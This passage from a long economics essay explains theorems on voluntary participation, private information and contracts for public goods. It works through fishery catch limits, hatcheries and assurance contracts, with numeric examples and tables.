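Each of them does better by staying out when the other joins. Changing the mechanism would not help, because the two would both join only if they got 5.197 + 6.079 = 11.276 between them, and the most they can achieve together is 10.047. Saijo and Yamato prove a general version of this for two people, assuming only that a person who joins alone then does whatever is best for that person.

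Their Theorem 2 extends the example to any number of people who each value the good at β ln y, where β can differ from person to person. No Lindahl mechanism satisfies voluntary participation for any such group. In a Lindahl mechanism, each person pays exactly their own β. In a group of n people, the payment of whoever pays least increases the amount of the good by a factor of at most n/(n − 1), which is worth at most β ln(n/(n − 1)) to that person. This bound is 0.69β for two people and falls as the group grows, to 0.11β for ten, so that person always pays more than they gain by joining.

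Theorem 1 concerns people whose satisfaction is α ln x + (1 − α) ln y, where x is the money they keep and α is the weight they put on it. Here a Lindahl mechanism sometimes works, but less and less often as the group grows. The person who contributes least will stay out if their α is above a threshold that depends on the size of the group:

| People | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
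| Threshold for α | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |

In a group of two, the smaller contributor is sure to gain by staying out if they care more about money than about the public good, but in a group of a hundred, a weight of 0.2% on money is enough. Saijo and Yamato see this as support for economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide public goods.

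The result does not depend on efficiency. Saijo and Yamato also look at the simplest arrangement, in which each participant gives whatever they like. In the example with two people, if both take part, the second gives 3 units and the first gives nothing. If the second person stays out, the first gives 2 units, and the second ends up with 6.079 instead of 4.296.

Their most general theorem covers groups of any size and almost any mechanism. The mechanism must always have an equilibrium, never spend more than people put in, and satisfy what they call contribution monotonicity, which means that existing members do not contribute more in total when a newcomer joins. When the last person joins, the others therefore pay no more in total than before, so the amount of the good rises by no more than the newcomer pays. The newcomer gives up at least one unit of money for each extra unit of the good.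 If one unit of money is worth at least as much to that person as one more unit of the good, that person loses by joining. Under a Lindahl mechanism in the β ln y case, there is always someone for whom this is true.

### Do these theorems apply to fishing?

Restraint in fishing is like a public good, because a boat that stays in harbour helps everyone who still fishes. Two important differences are that a fisher outside an agreement responds to others' restraint by fishing more, and that staying out of the agreement does not commit the fisher to anything.

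The second difference explains why Saijo and Yamato's theorem for two people does not carry over to two fishers. In their game, a person who stays out cannot contribute even if they want to. This restriction benefits the second person in the example, who would otherwise buy 3 units of the good alone. If people who stayed out could still contribute, the two would get 5.197 and 4.296 without a contract, or 9.493 in total. A contract worth 10.047 in total could then make both better off. A contract can likewise raise both fishers' profits.

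As for the first difference, Alexander's lake shows what happens when outsiders do not respond. An owner without a filter has no reason to change anything when others install theirs. In problems of this kind, according to *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022), a stable coalition is just large enough for its members to gain from acting. On the lake, a filter costs $300 and brings each farm $1, so the stable coalition has 301 members. They earn $1 each, and the 699 outsiders earn $301 each. If one member left, the other 300 would only break even and would switch off their filters, leaving everyone with nothing. With the stable coalition, the farms together earn about 30% of the possible profit. In the 12 − E model with three or more fishers, no coalition is stable by the same test, so the outsiders' response makes matters worse.

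The argument behind the general theorem does carry over, in a simpler form. Suppose every fisher but one has joined, and the members will neither cut their fleet nor pay anything if the last one joins. As an outsider, the last fisher has already chosen the most profitable number of boats given the size of the members' fleet. No number the agreement could prescribe will earn more, so the fisher cannot gain by joining.

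With three fishers, the two members send 2 boats each whether or not the third joins. The third would have to cut from 4 boats to 2 and would get nothing in return, since the members were already holding back. With two fishers, each cuts from 4 boats to 3 only if the other does the same, and both gain.

An agreement that lapses when someone stays out restores this exchange for larger groups. If the third fisher refuses to join, the other two go back to 3 boats each, and the third gets 9 instead of 12. Contribution monotonicity excludes such agreements, because their members restrain themselves more when another fisher joins than when that fisher stays out. Saijo and Yamato's theorem therefore does not cover them, so it does not prove that every voluntary arrangement fails.

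Saijo and Yamato note that a mechanism could work if its designer cancelled it whenever anyone stayed out, but the designer would need the power to stop everyone from producing the public good on their own. Cancelling a fishing agreement takes less power, since everyone goes back to fishing as before. The remaining difficulty is stopping the others from making a new agreement without the outsider, which six or more fishers would have some reason to do.

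### Does the Coase theorem survive a choice to stay away?

The Coase theorem predicts that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome, which appears to contradict these results. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reply that the theorem assumes everyone takes part in the bargaining. If participation is voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can make a deal.

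Dixit and Olson analyse a public good that is either provided or not. Suppose a hatchery would cost 100 and be worth 30 to each of ten fishers. The fishers who come to a meeting build it if they gain by doing so, and split the cost. At least four have to come, because three would have to pay 33.3 each for something worth 30. If exactly four come, each pays 25 and gains 5. None of them wants to stay away, because the hatchery would then not be built. This equilibrium is efficient, but all ten fishers would rather be among the six who pay nothing and gain 30. In another equilibrium, nobody comes.

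If nothing settles who the four will be, each fisher might turn up with the same probability. In equilibrium, that probability is about 13%, and enough fishers turn up to build the hatchery only about 3% of the time. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their model ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

They also found that even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. In the hatchery example, suppose that coming to the meeting costs each fisher 0.1. Then the only equilibrium in which all ten behave alike is that nobody comes. Four chosen fishers would still come, since each gains 5, but someone would have to choose them. Dixit and Olson suggest a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. However, *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports that people who played their game in the laboratory did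 better than Dixit and Olson had predicted.

*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva 2016) asks how far the Coase theorem holds if anyone can write any contract. In the model, people first decide whether to take part in negotiations. Those who take part propose contracts, and each then decides which to sign. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed. Ellingsen and Paltseva exclude equilibria in which people fail to sign only because they expect others not to. The outcome is then always efficient with two people, but in some situations with more than two it is never efficient.

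If one of three people stays away, the other two can still gain by making a contract with each other, whereas if one of two stays away, the other has nobody left to make a contract with. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) recounts a four-person example from Ellingsen and Paltseva. Each person has one unit of money, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Nobody contributes alone, since that would cost 1 and bring back 0.4. If all four make a contract, they contribute everything and end up with 1.6 each. If one stays away, the other three still gain by contributing, because each unit brings the three of them 1.2 in total. They end up with 1.2 each, and the one who stayed away has 2.2.

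Ellingsen and Paltseva's remedy is to change what people own. People can gain by staying out of others' agreements because everyone has the right to act as they please. If the fishers owned the fishery collectively, and nobody could fish without the group's consent, a fisher who refused to take part would earn nothing instead of sending out 4 boats and earning 16. A full agreement would then be stable for any number of fishers. This requires the fishers to already have the right to exclude others, which no one has under open access.

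However, being able to exclude people does not always lead to an efficient outcome. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) consider club goods, which providers can keep others from using. They give examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient because some people do better by letting others provide the good and then negotiating for access.

### Okada's argument that renegotiation restores efficiency

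All these results give people only one chance to join. Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, points out that this is unrealistic. If a partial agreement is inefficient, everyone, including the outsider, could gain by replacing it with a full one, so they have a reason to keep negotiating. Okada argues that this makes staying out less attractive, even though the others would have to pay the outsider to come in.

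Okada's example has three people with one unit of money each, and every unit contributed is worth 0.6 to each of them. If all three make a contract to contribute, they get 1.8 each. If one stays out and the other two do so, the outsider gets 2.2 and the others get 1.2 each. The total is then 4.6, which is 0.8 less than the 5.4 possible. If all three later split that 0.8 equally, the outsider gets 2.47 and the others get 1.47 each.

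But the two who came can foresee this. If they sign nothing, all three will meet again on equal terms and get 1.8 each. Since 1.8 is more than 1.47, they refuse to sign a contract without the third, who therefore only causes a delay by staying out.

The same reasoning applies to five fishers in the 12 − E model. Okada's contracts commit their members to a level of effort, so a coalition moves first, as in the work of Gilles and colleagues. Under a full agreement, each fisher earns 7.2. If one stays out and four sign, the outsider earns 9 and the four earn 4.5 each. A later deal that split the remaining gain of 9 equally would raise the outsider to 10.8 and the others to 6.3. The four therefore do better to wait for 7.2, as long as the chance that the talks break off for good is below about 64%. If the talks break off with nothing signed, each fisher earns only 4.

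Okada formalizes this in two theorems about a bargaining process with many rounds. In each round, outsiders can join, a randomly chosen member proposes a contract with payments, and the contract takes effect if every member accepts it. The talks then end with a fixed probability or go on to another round. Okada considers only strategies that depend on who has joined and what contract is in force, not on who behaved badly in the past.

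According to Theorem 1, if the talks are unlikely to break off, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once and they divide the gain over having no agreement in proportion to their bargaining power. According to Theorem 2, in every equilibrium of this kind in which no one chooses at random, everyone joins within n rounds unless the talks end first.

Theorem 2 also requires that bringing in an outsider always increases the combined earnings of the group and that outsider. In the 12 − E model, this is true whenever the coalition chooses the effort that is best for itself, but not for every effort it could choose. If all the members stayed in harbour and the only outsider sent out 6 boats, the total would already be 36, the maximum. In Okada's example of a game without this property, one person stays out for good, although the total is again already as large as it can be.

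Two of Okada's other assumptions are more restrictive for fishing. The first theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. In another equilibrium nobody ever joins, and Okada excludes it by assuming that someone takes part in the first round. The second theorem assumes that people cannot leave once they have joined. If they can leave, an inefficient coalition may re-form in every round, and efficiency is again possible but not guaranteed. Okada accepts that "morals, political conditions, and public opinion" would need to hold signatories to a treaty.

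The results of Dixit and Olson and of Ellingsen and Paltseva still apply when people have only one real chance to join, and Okada agrees that a small group is then the typical outcome. But this reply shows that the gain from staying out depends on the others being willing to go ahead without the outsider, and that those others may do better by waiting.

Fishers who keep fishing while they negotiate may have a smaller stock to share by the time they agree. Okada's model leaves out this loss because each round is like the last. Okada also assumes, as do Saijo and Yamato, that everyone knows what an agreement is worth to everyone else.

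## Proofs that private information can block unanimous agreement

Unlike the fishers in the proofs about outsiders, real fishers usually don't know one another's costs, and that alone can prevent an agreement. In most of the proofs below, the arrangement needs everyone's consent, so nobody can profit by staying out. The arrangement can still fail because no one can tell which fishers need compensation and which only say they do.

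### Why honesty has to pay

Suppose a catch limit would bring in an extra 2 per fisher, all paid into a common fund. Obeying the limit costs some fishers nothing, because they can switch to another stock, and costs others 3. The two costs are equally likely, and each fisher knows only their own. The average cost is 1.5, so in a large group the limit is almost certainly worth having. If costs were public, the fund could pay 3 to each high-cost fisher and have about 0.5 per fisher left over.

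When costs are private, the fund can base payments only on what people report. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying when everyone else tells the truth. This mechanism is not incentive compatible if the leftover money goes to the fishers who report no cost, because they get about 1 each and any of them could get 3 by claiming the high cost.

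The fishers need rules that are incentive compatible, reach the efficient decision, pay out no more than the fund contains, and satisfy voluntary participation. Voluntary participation here means that each fisher, knowing their own cost, expects to do at least as well as with no limit. Each condition is easy to meet alone, and the theorems show when no rules can meet all four.

Economists can assume honesty in these proofs, even though real bargainers bluff, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask the players for their private information, work out how each would have bluffed, and implement the outcome. Anyone who gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by playing the original game differently, which can't happen in an equilibrium. A proof about honest mechanisms therefore covers every form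 of bargaining.

### Two parties

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) applies this to a simple deal in which one person owns an object, such as a fishing licence, and another may want to buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its range. If the two ranges overlap, no incentive-compatible mechanism that both would join voluntarily is efficient unless someone else puts in money.

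Suppose the licence's value to the owner and its value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Giving each side the entire gain from the sale makes both honest. If the licence is worth 0.4 to the owner and 0.6 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4 and the owner receives 0.6. Neither can get a better price by lying, but someone has to cover the shortfall of 0.2. The average shortfall is 1/6.

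A fixed entry fee cannot cover this subsidy, because some buyers and owners would refuse to pay it. A buyer to whom the licence is worth almost nothing expects almost no gain, as does an owner who values it at nearly 1, so they would refuse any fee. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that every other efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism gives each side the same expected gain as this mechanism, apart from a fixed sum. They all therefore require the subsidy of 1/6.

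The loss from private information is modest in this case. Under the best mechanism, the owner sells the licence whenever the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the owner does, which achieves 84% of the possible gain. A simple game produces this result: both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, an owner with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

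The theorem also requires uncertainty about whether a deal is worthwhile. If the seller's value were certain to be below 1 and the buyer's above 2, they could always trade at 1.5. The theorem also doesn't cover values limited to a few separate levels. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 that either side can refuse is efficient in that case.

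### Why large groups do worse

The catch limit also has only two possible costs, so a pair of fishers may be able to agree on it. To see when a group can agree, let P be the chance that the limit is adopted if a particular fisher reports no cost, and Q the chance if that fisher reports a cost of 3.

A fisher whose cost really is 3 must expect at least 3Q from the fund, or they would refuse to join. A fisher with no cost could make the same claim and collect the same money, so honesty must bring that fisher at least 3Q too. The fund holds 2 per fisher if the limit goes through, which happens with probability (P + Q)/2, so on average it has P + Q per fisher to pay out. It can meet the claims only if P + Q is at least 3Q, that is, if

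P ≥ 2Q.

One fisher's report of no cost must at least double the chance of a limit.

With two fishers, the limit is worthwhile unless both have the high cost, so P is 1 and Q is 1/2, which is just enough. If one reports no cost and the other reports 3, the fund of 4 pays them 1 and 3. If both report no cost, it pays them 2 each. A fisher with no cost expects 1.5 whether they lie or not, so honesty is an equilibrium. Three fishers can also reach the efficient decision, but four or more cannot. In a large group, one report hardly affects the decision, so P and Q are almost equal. The fund then has to pay everyone 3, but it has only 2 per fisher.

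Larger groups can still agree when an unusually high proportion of fishers report no cost. Under the best voluntary rules, a large group adopts the limit only if about two thirds of its fishers report no cost, although the limit is worthwhile if more than one third do.

| Fishers | Chance that the limit is worthwhile | Highest chance of a limit under voluntary rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
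| 5 | 81% | 54% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 20 | 94% | 16% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 0.1% |

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves the general result. If everyone has a veto and people's values are private and independent, then under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient. With only two parties, that knowledge would have been enough for a deal.

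Fishers' costs are seldom independent, because boats from the same harbour face similar conditions. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allow for such dependence. Neighbours can know a good deal about one another, as long as knowing one person's situation is almost no help in predicting the average of the whole group. The paper considers only anonymous rules, in which the decision depends on how many people report each value and not on who reports it, and it requires the rules to be similar from one large group to the next.

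As the group grows, both the decision and each person's payment then become independent of what anyone reports. Payments therefore can't be aimed at the people who lose from the change, and the group cannot afford to compensate everybody, so the losers use their veto. Lehrer and Neeman give an example in which each person gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 1 otherwise, and immediate neighbours tend to be alike. They prove that the chance of agreement in this example is at most proportional to 1/√n. They suggest this is one reason efficient reforms take so long, and cite the slow spread of joint operation in American oil fields.

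Agreement fails in these proofs even though nobody holds out for a better offer. People with a veto commonly block agreement by rejecting a profitable offer in the hope of a better one, like the holdouts on Alexander's lake, but Lehrer and Neeman assume that people accept any offer that leaves them no worse off.

### Roemer's lake of fisherfolk

In *A Public Ownership Resolution of the Tragedy of the Commons*, the economist John Roemer (1989) asks what would happen if fishers owned their fishery together and nobody could opt out. His fishers share a lake and, like those in the 12 − E model, each decide how much to fish by taking the others' effort as given. Efficiency requires running the lake as a single firm, because if it were divided into private plots, fishing on one would affect the catch on the others.

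A public owner has to know people's abilities before it can share out the work and the fish efficiently. Roemer wants rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each person whatever the others do. This is stricter than incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest. The rules must also be anonymous, so people's shares depend on their traits and not their names.

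According to a theorem that Roemer draws from work by Louis Makowski and Joseph Ostroy, no such rules are efficient for every economy with a finite number of people. In a small economy, some people can move prices in their own favour by holding back what they supply. Roemer's solution is for economies so large that no one person can affect prices. If everyone knows the same fishing technology, each fisher earns what their labour adds to the catch, plus an equal share of the profits.

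The theorem applies to compulsory schemes as much as to contracts because it does not depend on a right to refuse, so it is not evidence against voluntary arrangements in particular. In Roemer's positive result, where people only choose how much to work at a going rate, large groups make honesty easier to obtain, whereas they make agreement harder when everyone has a veto.

### What compulsion adds

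If nobody can opt out, the group can easily make an efficient decision about the catch limit. One method, the Groves mechanism, pays each fisher the total gain that all the others report from the limit. Each fisher then receives the gain of the whole group and wants it to make the right decision, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy.

With n fishers, the mechanism runs a deficit because it hands out the total gain from the limit n times, but the limit creates that gain only once. A hundred fishers gain about 50 in total, so the deficit is about 4,950. A compulsory charge of 49.5 on each fisher would cover this on average without changing anyone's incentive to be honest. After the charge, a fisher with no cost expects to gain about 2, but a fisher with a cost of 3 expects to lose about 1.

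Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a scheme that always balances, now called the expected-externality mechanism. It pays each fisher the gain that the others can expect given that fisher's report, and collects the money from the others. Honesty is still an equilibrium, though no longer a dominant strategy. In the group of a hundred, one report changes the decision about three times in 10,000, so almost no money changes hands apart from equal shares of the fund. Everyone gets 2 and obeys the limit. Half of the fishers have a cost of 3, so they lose 1 each and would have vetoed the scheme if they could.

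However, they would have signed up if the offer had come before they knew their own costs, when every fisher expected to gain about 0.5. The mechanism is therefore voluntary if people commit early enough, and a contract covering many future decisions might work the same way. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, uses a similar argument to justify judging schemes by total gains, since people who meet many such situations will gain from some and lose from others. This doesn't help if the same fishers always have the high costs and already know it.

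### Farrell's ill-informed official

A government needs considerable skill to run the expected-externality mechanism. In *Information and the Coase Theorem*, Farrell (1987) asks whether bargaining over property rights is better than reasonable alternatives, and also considers the difficulties of centralized decisions. Farrell calls an official with little information a "bumbling bureaucrat".

In the catch-limit example, suppose the official knows only the average cost and always imposes the limit. This yields an average of 0.5 per fisher. With two fishers, the best voluntary rules yield 0.75 each, because they avoid the limit when both costs are high. With five fishers, they yield 0.54, still more than the official achieves. With six, they yield 0.47. With a hundred, they yield almost nothing, while the official makes the right decision 99.96% of the time.

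The official does have to be right about the average cost. If it were 2.5 and the official believed it was 1.5, the limit would lose the fishers 0.5 each. Rules that need everyone's consent would not allow that loss. Robson and Skaperdas (2002) say in *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem* that a bumbling bureaucrat can sometimes choose the more efficient assignment of rights from a few simple facts and sometimes cannot, and that little more can be said in general.

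*A theory of (de)centralization* (Klibanoff and Poitevin, 2022) compares two ways to decide on a project that benefits one district and harms another, when each district has private information about its own benefit or harm. In the first, a well-meaning central authority listens to both districts but can't verify what they say or commit to paying them for honesty. In the second, one district makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The central authority does better than every version of this bargaining only if the harm to the neighbour is large and the districts are fairly alike. In those cases, it does best to ignore what the districts say and impose a uniform policy.

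Maskin objects to blaming externalities for the failure of bargaining. In his example, an apple grower offers a beekeeper money to keep more bees, which pollinate the apple trees. The grower doesn't know the beekeeper's costs, so he offers less than the bees are worth to him, and the beekeeper sometimes refuses even though a higher offer would have benefited both. The same would happen with any good that had a single buyer. If there are many growers and beekeepers, and the bees pollinate only the trees of growers who pay, a contract at a single price is almost efficient.

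If the bees fly everywhere, growers who stay out of the contract can benefit without paying. Maskin would have the government charge them the fee that the contract specifies. In his example, the contract selects about three quarters of the growers at random to pay 0.5 each. Someone who stays out pays 0.5 for certain, so everyone prefers to join if the others are going ahead. But by Maskin's figures, the three eighths of growers who value pollination least would be better off with no contract at all. A fishery that charged outsiders in this way could get everyone to sign and still leave some of them worse off.

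### Ways around the theorems

One of the more important assumptions in these proofs is that each fisher's cost is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all fishers have the same cost because they all depend on the price of fuel, and that they know this cost but outsiders don't. The group could adopt the limit if everyone reports no cost and fine everyone if the reports differ, so a lone liar would trigger the fine. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that even a slight correlation between costs can be enough to induce honest reports. Their mechanism offers each person a bet on what the others will report, with terms that depend on the person's own report, so that honest people break even and liars lose.

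Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this works in a large group. Whoever designs the bets has to know exactly how each person's costs relate to that person's beliefs about the others. If the bets depend only on the group as a whole, they become less effective as the group grows, because one fisher's cost gives almost no information about the average.

Whether an efficient agreement is possible also depends on who owns the licence at the start. In the licence example, one person owns all of it, so the owner always wants to exaggerate its value and the buyer always wants to understate it. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two people who each own half can reach the efficient outcome, in which the one who values the licence more buys the other out. Giving each partner the entire gain again leaves an average deficit of 1/6. But the partner who gains least now values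 the licence at 0.5 and still expects a gain of 1/8, from either buying or selling. Each partner can therefore pay an entry fee of up to 1/8, and the two fees can total up to 1/4, which is more than the deficit. Ausubel and colleagues report that efficiency is possible as long as neither partner owns more than 78.9%.

*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman 1999) extended the idea to pollution. If a factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and they understate how much they suffer. If each resident has a right to clean air, they overstate their suffering to get more compensation. A right to pollute up to some intermediate level can balance these temptations. This makes efficient voluntary bargaining possible for some problems, but others still require a small amount of coercion.

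The same idea can be applied to the catch limit. Suppose part of the limit applies even if the fishers fail to agree, and brings a proportional share of the costs and benefits. For a hundred fishers to reach the efficient decision voluntarily, whoever sets the rights would have to impose more than 99.9% of the full limit in advance, leaving the fishers to agree only on the remainder.

In *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, Grüner proposes a majority vote with equally shared costs as a different fallback. People who would lose from an efficient scheme may still prefer it to losing a vote, so they may all accept it. With four fishers and a limit that needs at least three votes, this fallback is just enough to make the efficient decision possible. It isn't enough in a large group, because a vote would pass only about half the time, and fishers with the high cost would rather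 risk the vote than accept the scheme.

Like McKelvey and Page's proof, Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are. Lehrer and Neeman's result for large groups does not need this assumption. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that without the assumption, two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

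The most pessimistic results are about decisions that bind the whole group at once. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each trading a separate item, the loss from private information shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders. A large group of fishers could therefore trade licences almost efficiently among themselves, even if they could never agree unanimously on how many licences to issue.

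## Contracts under which every fisher gains by joining

If fishers know one another's costs and a court enforces what they sign, several kinds of contract give every fisher a reason to join. Any one of them is a counterexample to the claim that no voluntary mechanism is ever efficient. The contracts differ in their other requirements and in whether fishers could still end up without an agreement.

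### Unanimity clauses

Suppose three fishers draw up a contract that limits each of them to 2 boats and is void unless all three sign. If they all sign, each earns 12. If anyone refuses, each sends 3 boats as before and earns 9. Signing earns a fisher 3 more if the other two also sign and makes no difference otherwise, so nobody can lose by signing.

If a single refusal cancels the contract for good, every fisher gains by signing, for any number of fishers above one. Each fisher gets 36/n by signing and 144/(n + 1)² by refusing. Signing brings more whenever (n + 1)² > 4n, which is the same as (n − 1)² > 0. Saijo and Yamato's general theorem does not cover this contract, because the contract violates contribution monotonicity.

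The fishers have to know who fishes the stock and that 6 boats is the best total, and they need a way to keep newcomers out. The court has to be able to count boats. As with two fishers, there is still a bad equilibrium in which nobody signs. It is fragile as long as signing is free, but if signing means losing even a morning's fishing, a fisher who expects someone else to refuse is better off not signing.

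### Would the others really give up?

The remaining fishers could still write a second contract without the one who refused, and each side would then earn 16. Split among n − 1 members, this is more than they would get by giving up if

16/(n − 1) > 144/(n + 1)²,

which simplifies to (n − 2)(n − 5) > 0. With three or four fishers, the rest do better to give up, so the threat is credible. With five it makes no difference. With six, the remaining five get 3.2 each by going ahead and 2.94 by giving up, so they are tempted to go ahead. A fisher who foresees this refuses to sign, and earns 16 instead of 6.

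The five would also fail the stability test, which assumes that the other four carry on when one leaves. The one who left would then earn 9. But the four would earn only 2.25 each by carrying on, compared with 2.94 if they gave up. A member who expects them to give up will stay, because staying earns 3.2 and leaving would earn 2.94. A group of five can therefore hold together in a fishery where a group of six cannot.

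### Minimum-participation clauses

A contract can also take effect once a set number of fishers have signed, even if others have not. The safest threshold is the size of the smallest group that gains by fishing jointly while the rest stay out, since a smaller group would have no reason to go ahead. A group of m out of n fishers gains if m(n − m + 2)² < (n + 1)².

| Fishers | Signatures needed | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Each, with no agreement | Whole rent, with contract | Whole rent, without |
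| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | – | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.2 | 16 | 2.94 | 32 | 17.63 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 1 | 32 | 11 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.34 | 5.76 | 0.33 | 23.04 | 6.53 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.0157 | 1.44 | 0.0141 | 12.96 | 1.41 |

When exactly the required number of fishers have signed, a member who withdrew would end the contract and be worse off, and no outsider would gain by joining. With a hundred fishers, the contract multiplies the rent of the fishery by nine, but eight outsiders take nearly all of the increase and the 92 members gain very little. Every fisher would therefore rather be an outsider, and the contract does not determine which eight will be.

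A unanimity clause would give each of the hundred fishers 0.36 if they could commit not to go ahead when the last one refuses to sign. Agreeing to pay one another a fine for going ahead would not commit them, because they would all be glad to waive it. They would have to owe the fine to someone outside the fishery who would refuse to waive it.

### The price of the last signature

Some fishers refuse to sign because they want a larger share. With three fishers, the contract is worth 36 in total and the other two would accept anything above 9 each, so the last to sign could demand almost 18. With six, a holdout who expects the others to go ahead can count on 16 by staying out. A full agreement adds 4 to the total, and if half of that goes to the holdout and half to the other five together, the holdout gets 18 and the others get 3.6 each.

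The fishery is still efficient in both cases, though one fisher gets half the rent. As on Alexander's lake, the agreement breaks down if several fishers try this. Such demands are harder to make if the contract fixes equal shares in advance and everyone signs or rejects it at the same time, because nobody knows who will be last.

A holdout can also wait until the others have spent their money. Ellingsen and Paltseva describe two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a plain one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to negotiate, the other does best to buy the plain cable and sell access to it afterwards for 10. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, so their combined gain falls from 16 to 15. A unanimity clause would not be credible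 here, since either family would gain by going ahead alone.

### Paying people to sign

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok looked for a contract without the bad equilibrium. In his example, a town needs a dike to hold back a flood. People may refuse to help because they fear that too few others will join and their work will be wasted, or because they hope the others will build it without them. An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted work, because work starts only if enough people agree to help. If the contract requires everyone to agree, nobody can free ride either. But with 25 people, the game this creates has more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike is built in only one of them. Any combination with at least two refusals is an equilibrium, because no single person can change the outcome.

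Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the contract fails. Suppose an organizer offers a contract to three fishers. If all three sign, each is limited to 2 boats and pays a fee of 1. If anyone refuses, the contract is void and the organizer pays 0.5 to each fisher who signed.

| | Both others sign | At least one other refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 11 | 9.5 |
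| Refuse | 9 | 9 |

Signing is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy, and nobody signing is no longer an equilibrium. The organizer never pays the bonus in equilibrium and can make it as small as they like. They could charge each fisher almost 3 and keep nearly the whole gain from the agreement, although Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to bring the fee down to their costs.

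The organizer bears the risk that one fisher will refuse out of spite or by mistake, in which case the organizer owes all the others a bonus. A court has to be able to enforce this debt, which Tabarrok compares to a lottery's duty to pay prizes after selling tickets. The organizer also has to know what the agreement is worth to each fisher, because anyone who gains less than the fee may refuse.

The contract performs much worse when each person's value for the good is private. In Tabarrok's example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable contract requires about half the people to accept, and it fails about half the time. By his profit formula, an organizer serving 100 people can expect a profit of about 2 from a good worth about 50 to them in total. With 10,000 people, the expected profit is about 20 from a good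 worth about 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* (LessWrong) therefore expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some known minimum. The contracts do seem to help in the laboratory. Cason and Zubrickas found that they increased the provision of public goods, according to *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017).

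For fishing, a more serious problem is that Tabarrok assumes nobody provides the good if the contract fails. With six fishers, one who refuses may expect the other five to go ahead anyway, and would then earn 16 instead of 6 minus the fee. A bonus for those who sign does not change that. The contract removes the fear that others won't sign, but it does not make it credible that they would provide nothing if one fisher refused.

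### Why a hatchery is easier to agree on than a catch limit

Tabarrok restricts his argument to goods that come in a natural size. A dike that is a foot too low is useless, so nobody can ride free if their help is needed to finish it. The hatchery in Dixit and Olson's kind of problem is similar, because three fishers would not build it but four would. A catch limit, however, can be a little looser or tighter. If one fisher drops out, the others may settle for a weaker limit, and the one who dropped out still benefits from it.

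*A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism* (Nishimura and Shinohara, 2007) suggests dividing such a good into steps and asking people to sign up for each step separately. Suppose two fishers can build a hatchery one tank at a time, at a cost of 10 per tank. The first tank is worth 12 to each of them, the second 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4. Building three tanks is efficient and leaves them 22 better off in total. If they decide only once whether to take part, and both join and share the cost equally, each gains 11. But a fisher who stays out gains 12, because the other will still build the first tank alone.

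Now suppose the fishers decide tank by tank, and the project ends if a tank is not funded. Neither would pay for the third tank alone, so both sign up, pay 5 each and gain 1 each. Neither would pay for the second tank alone either, even counting the gain of 1 from the third, so both sign up again. When they decide on the first tank, each therefore expects to gain 4 from the second and third together. This makes the first tank worth 16 to either fisher, so one of them pays for it alone. That fisher gains 6 overall and the other gains 16, for the full total of 22.

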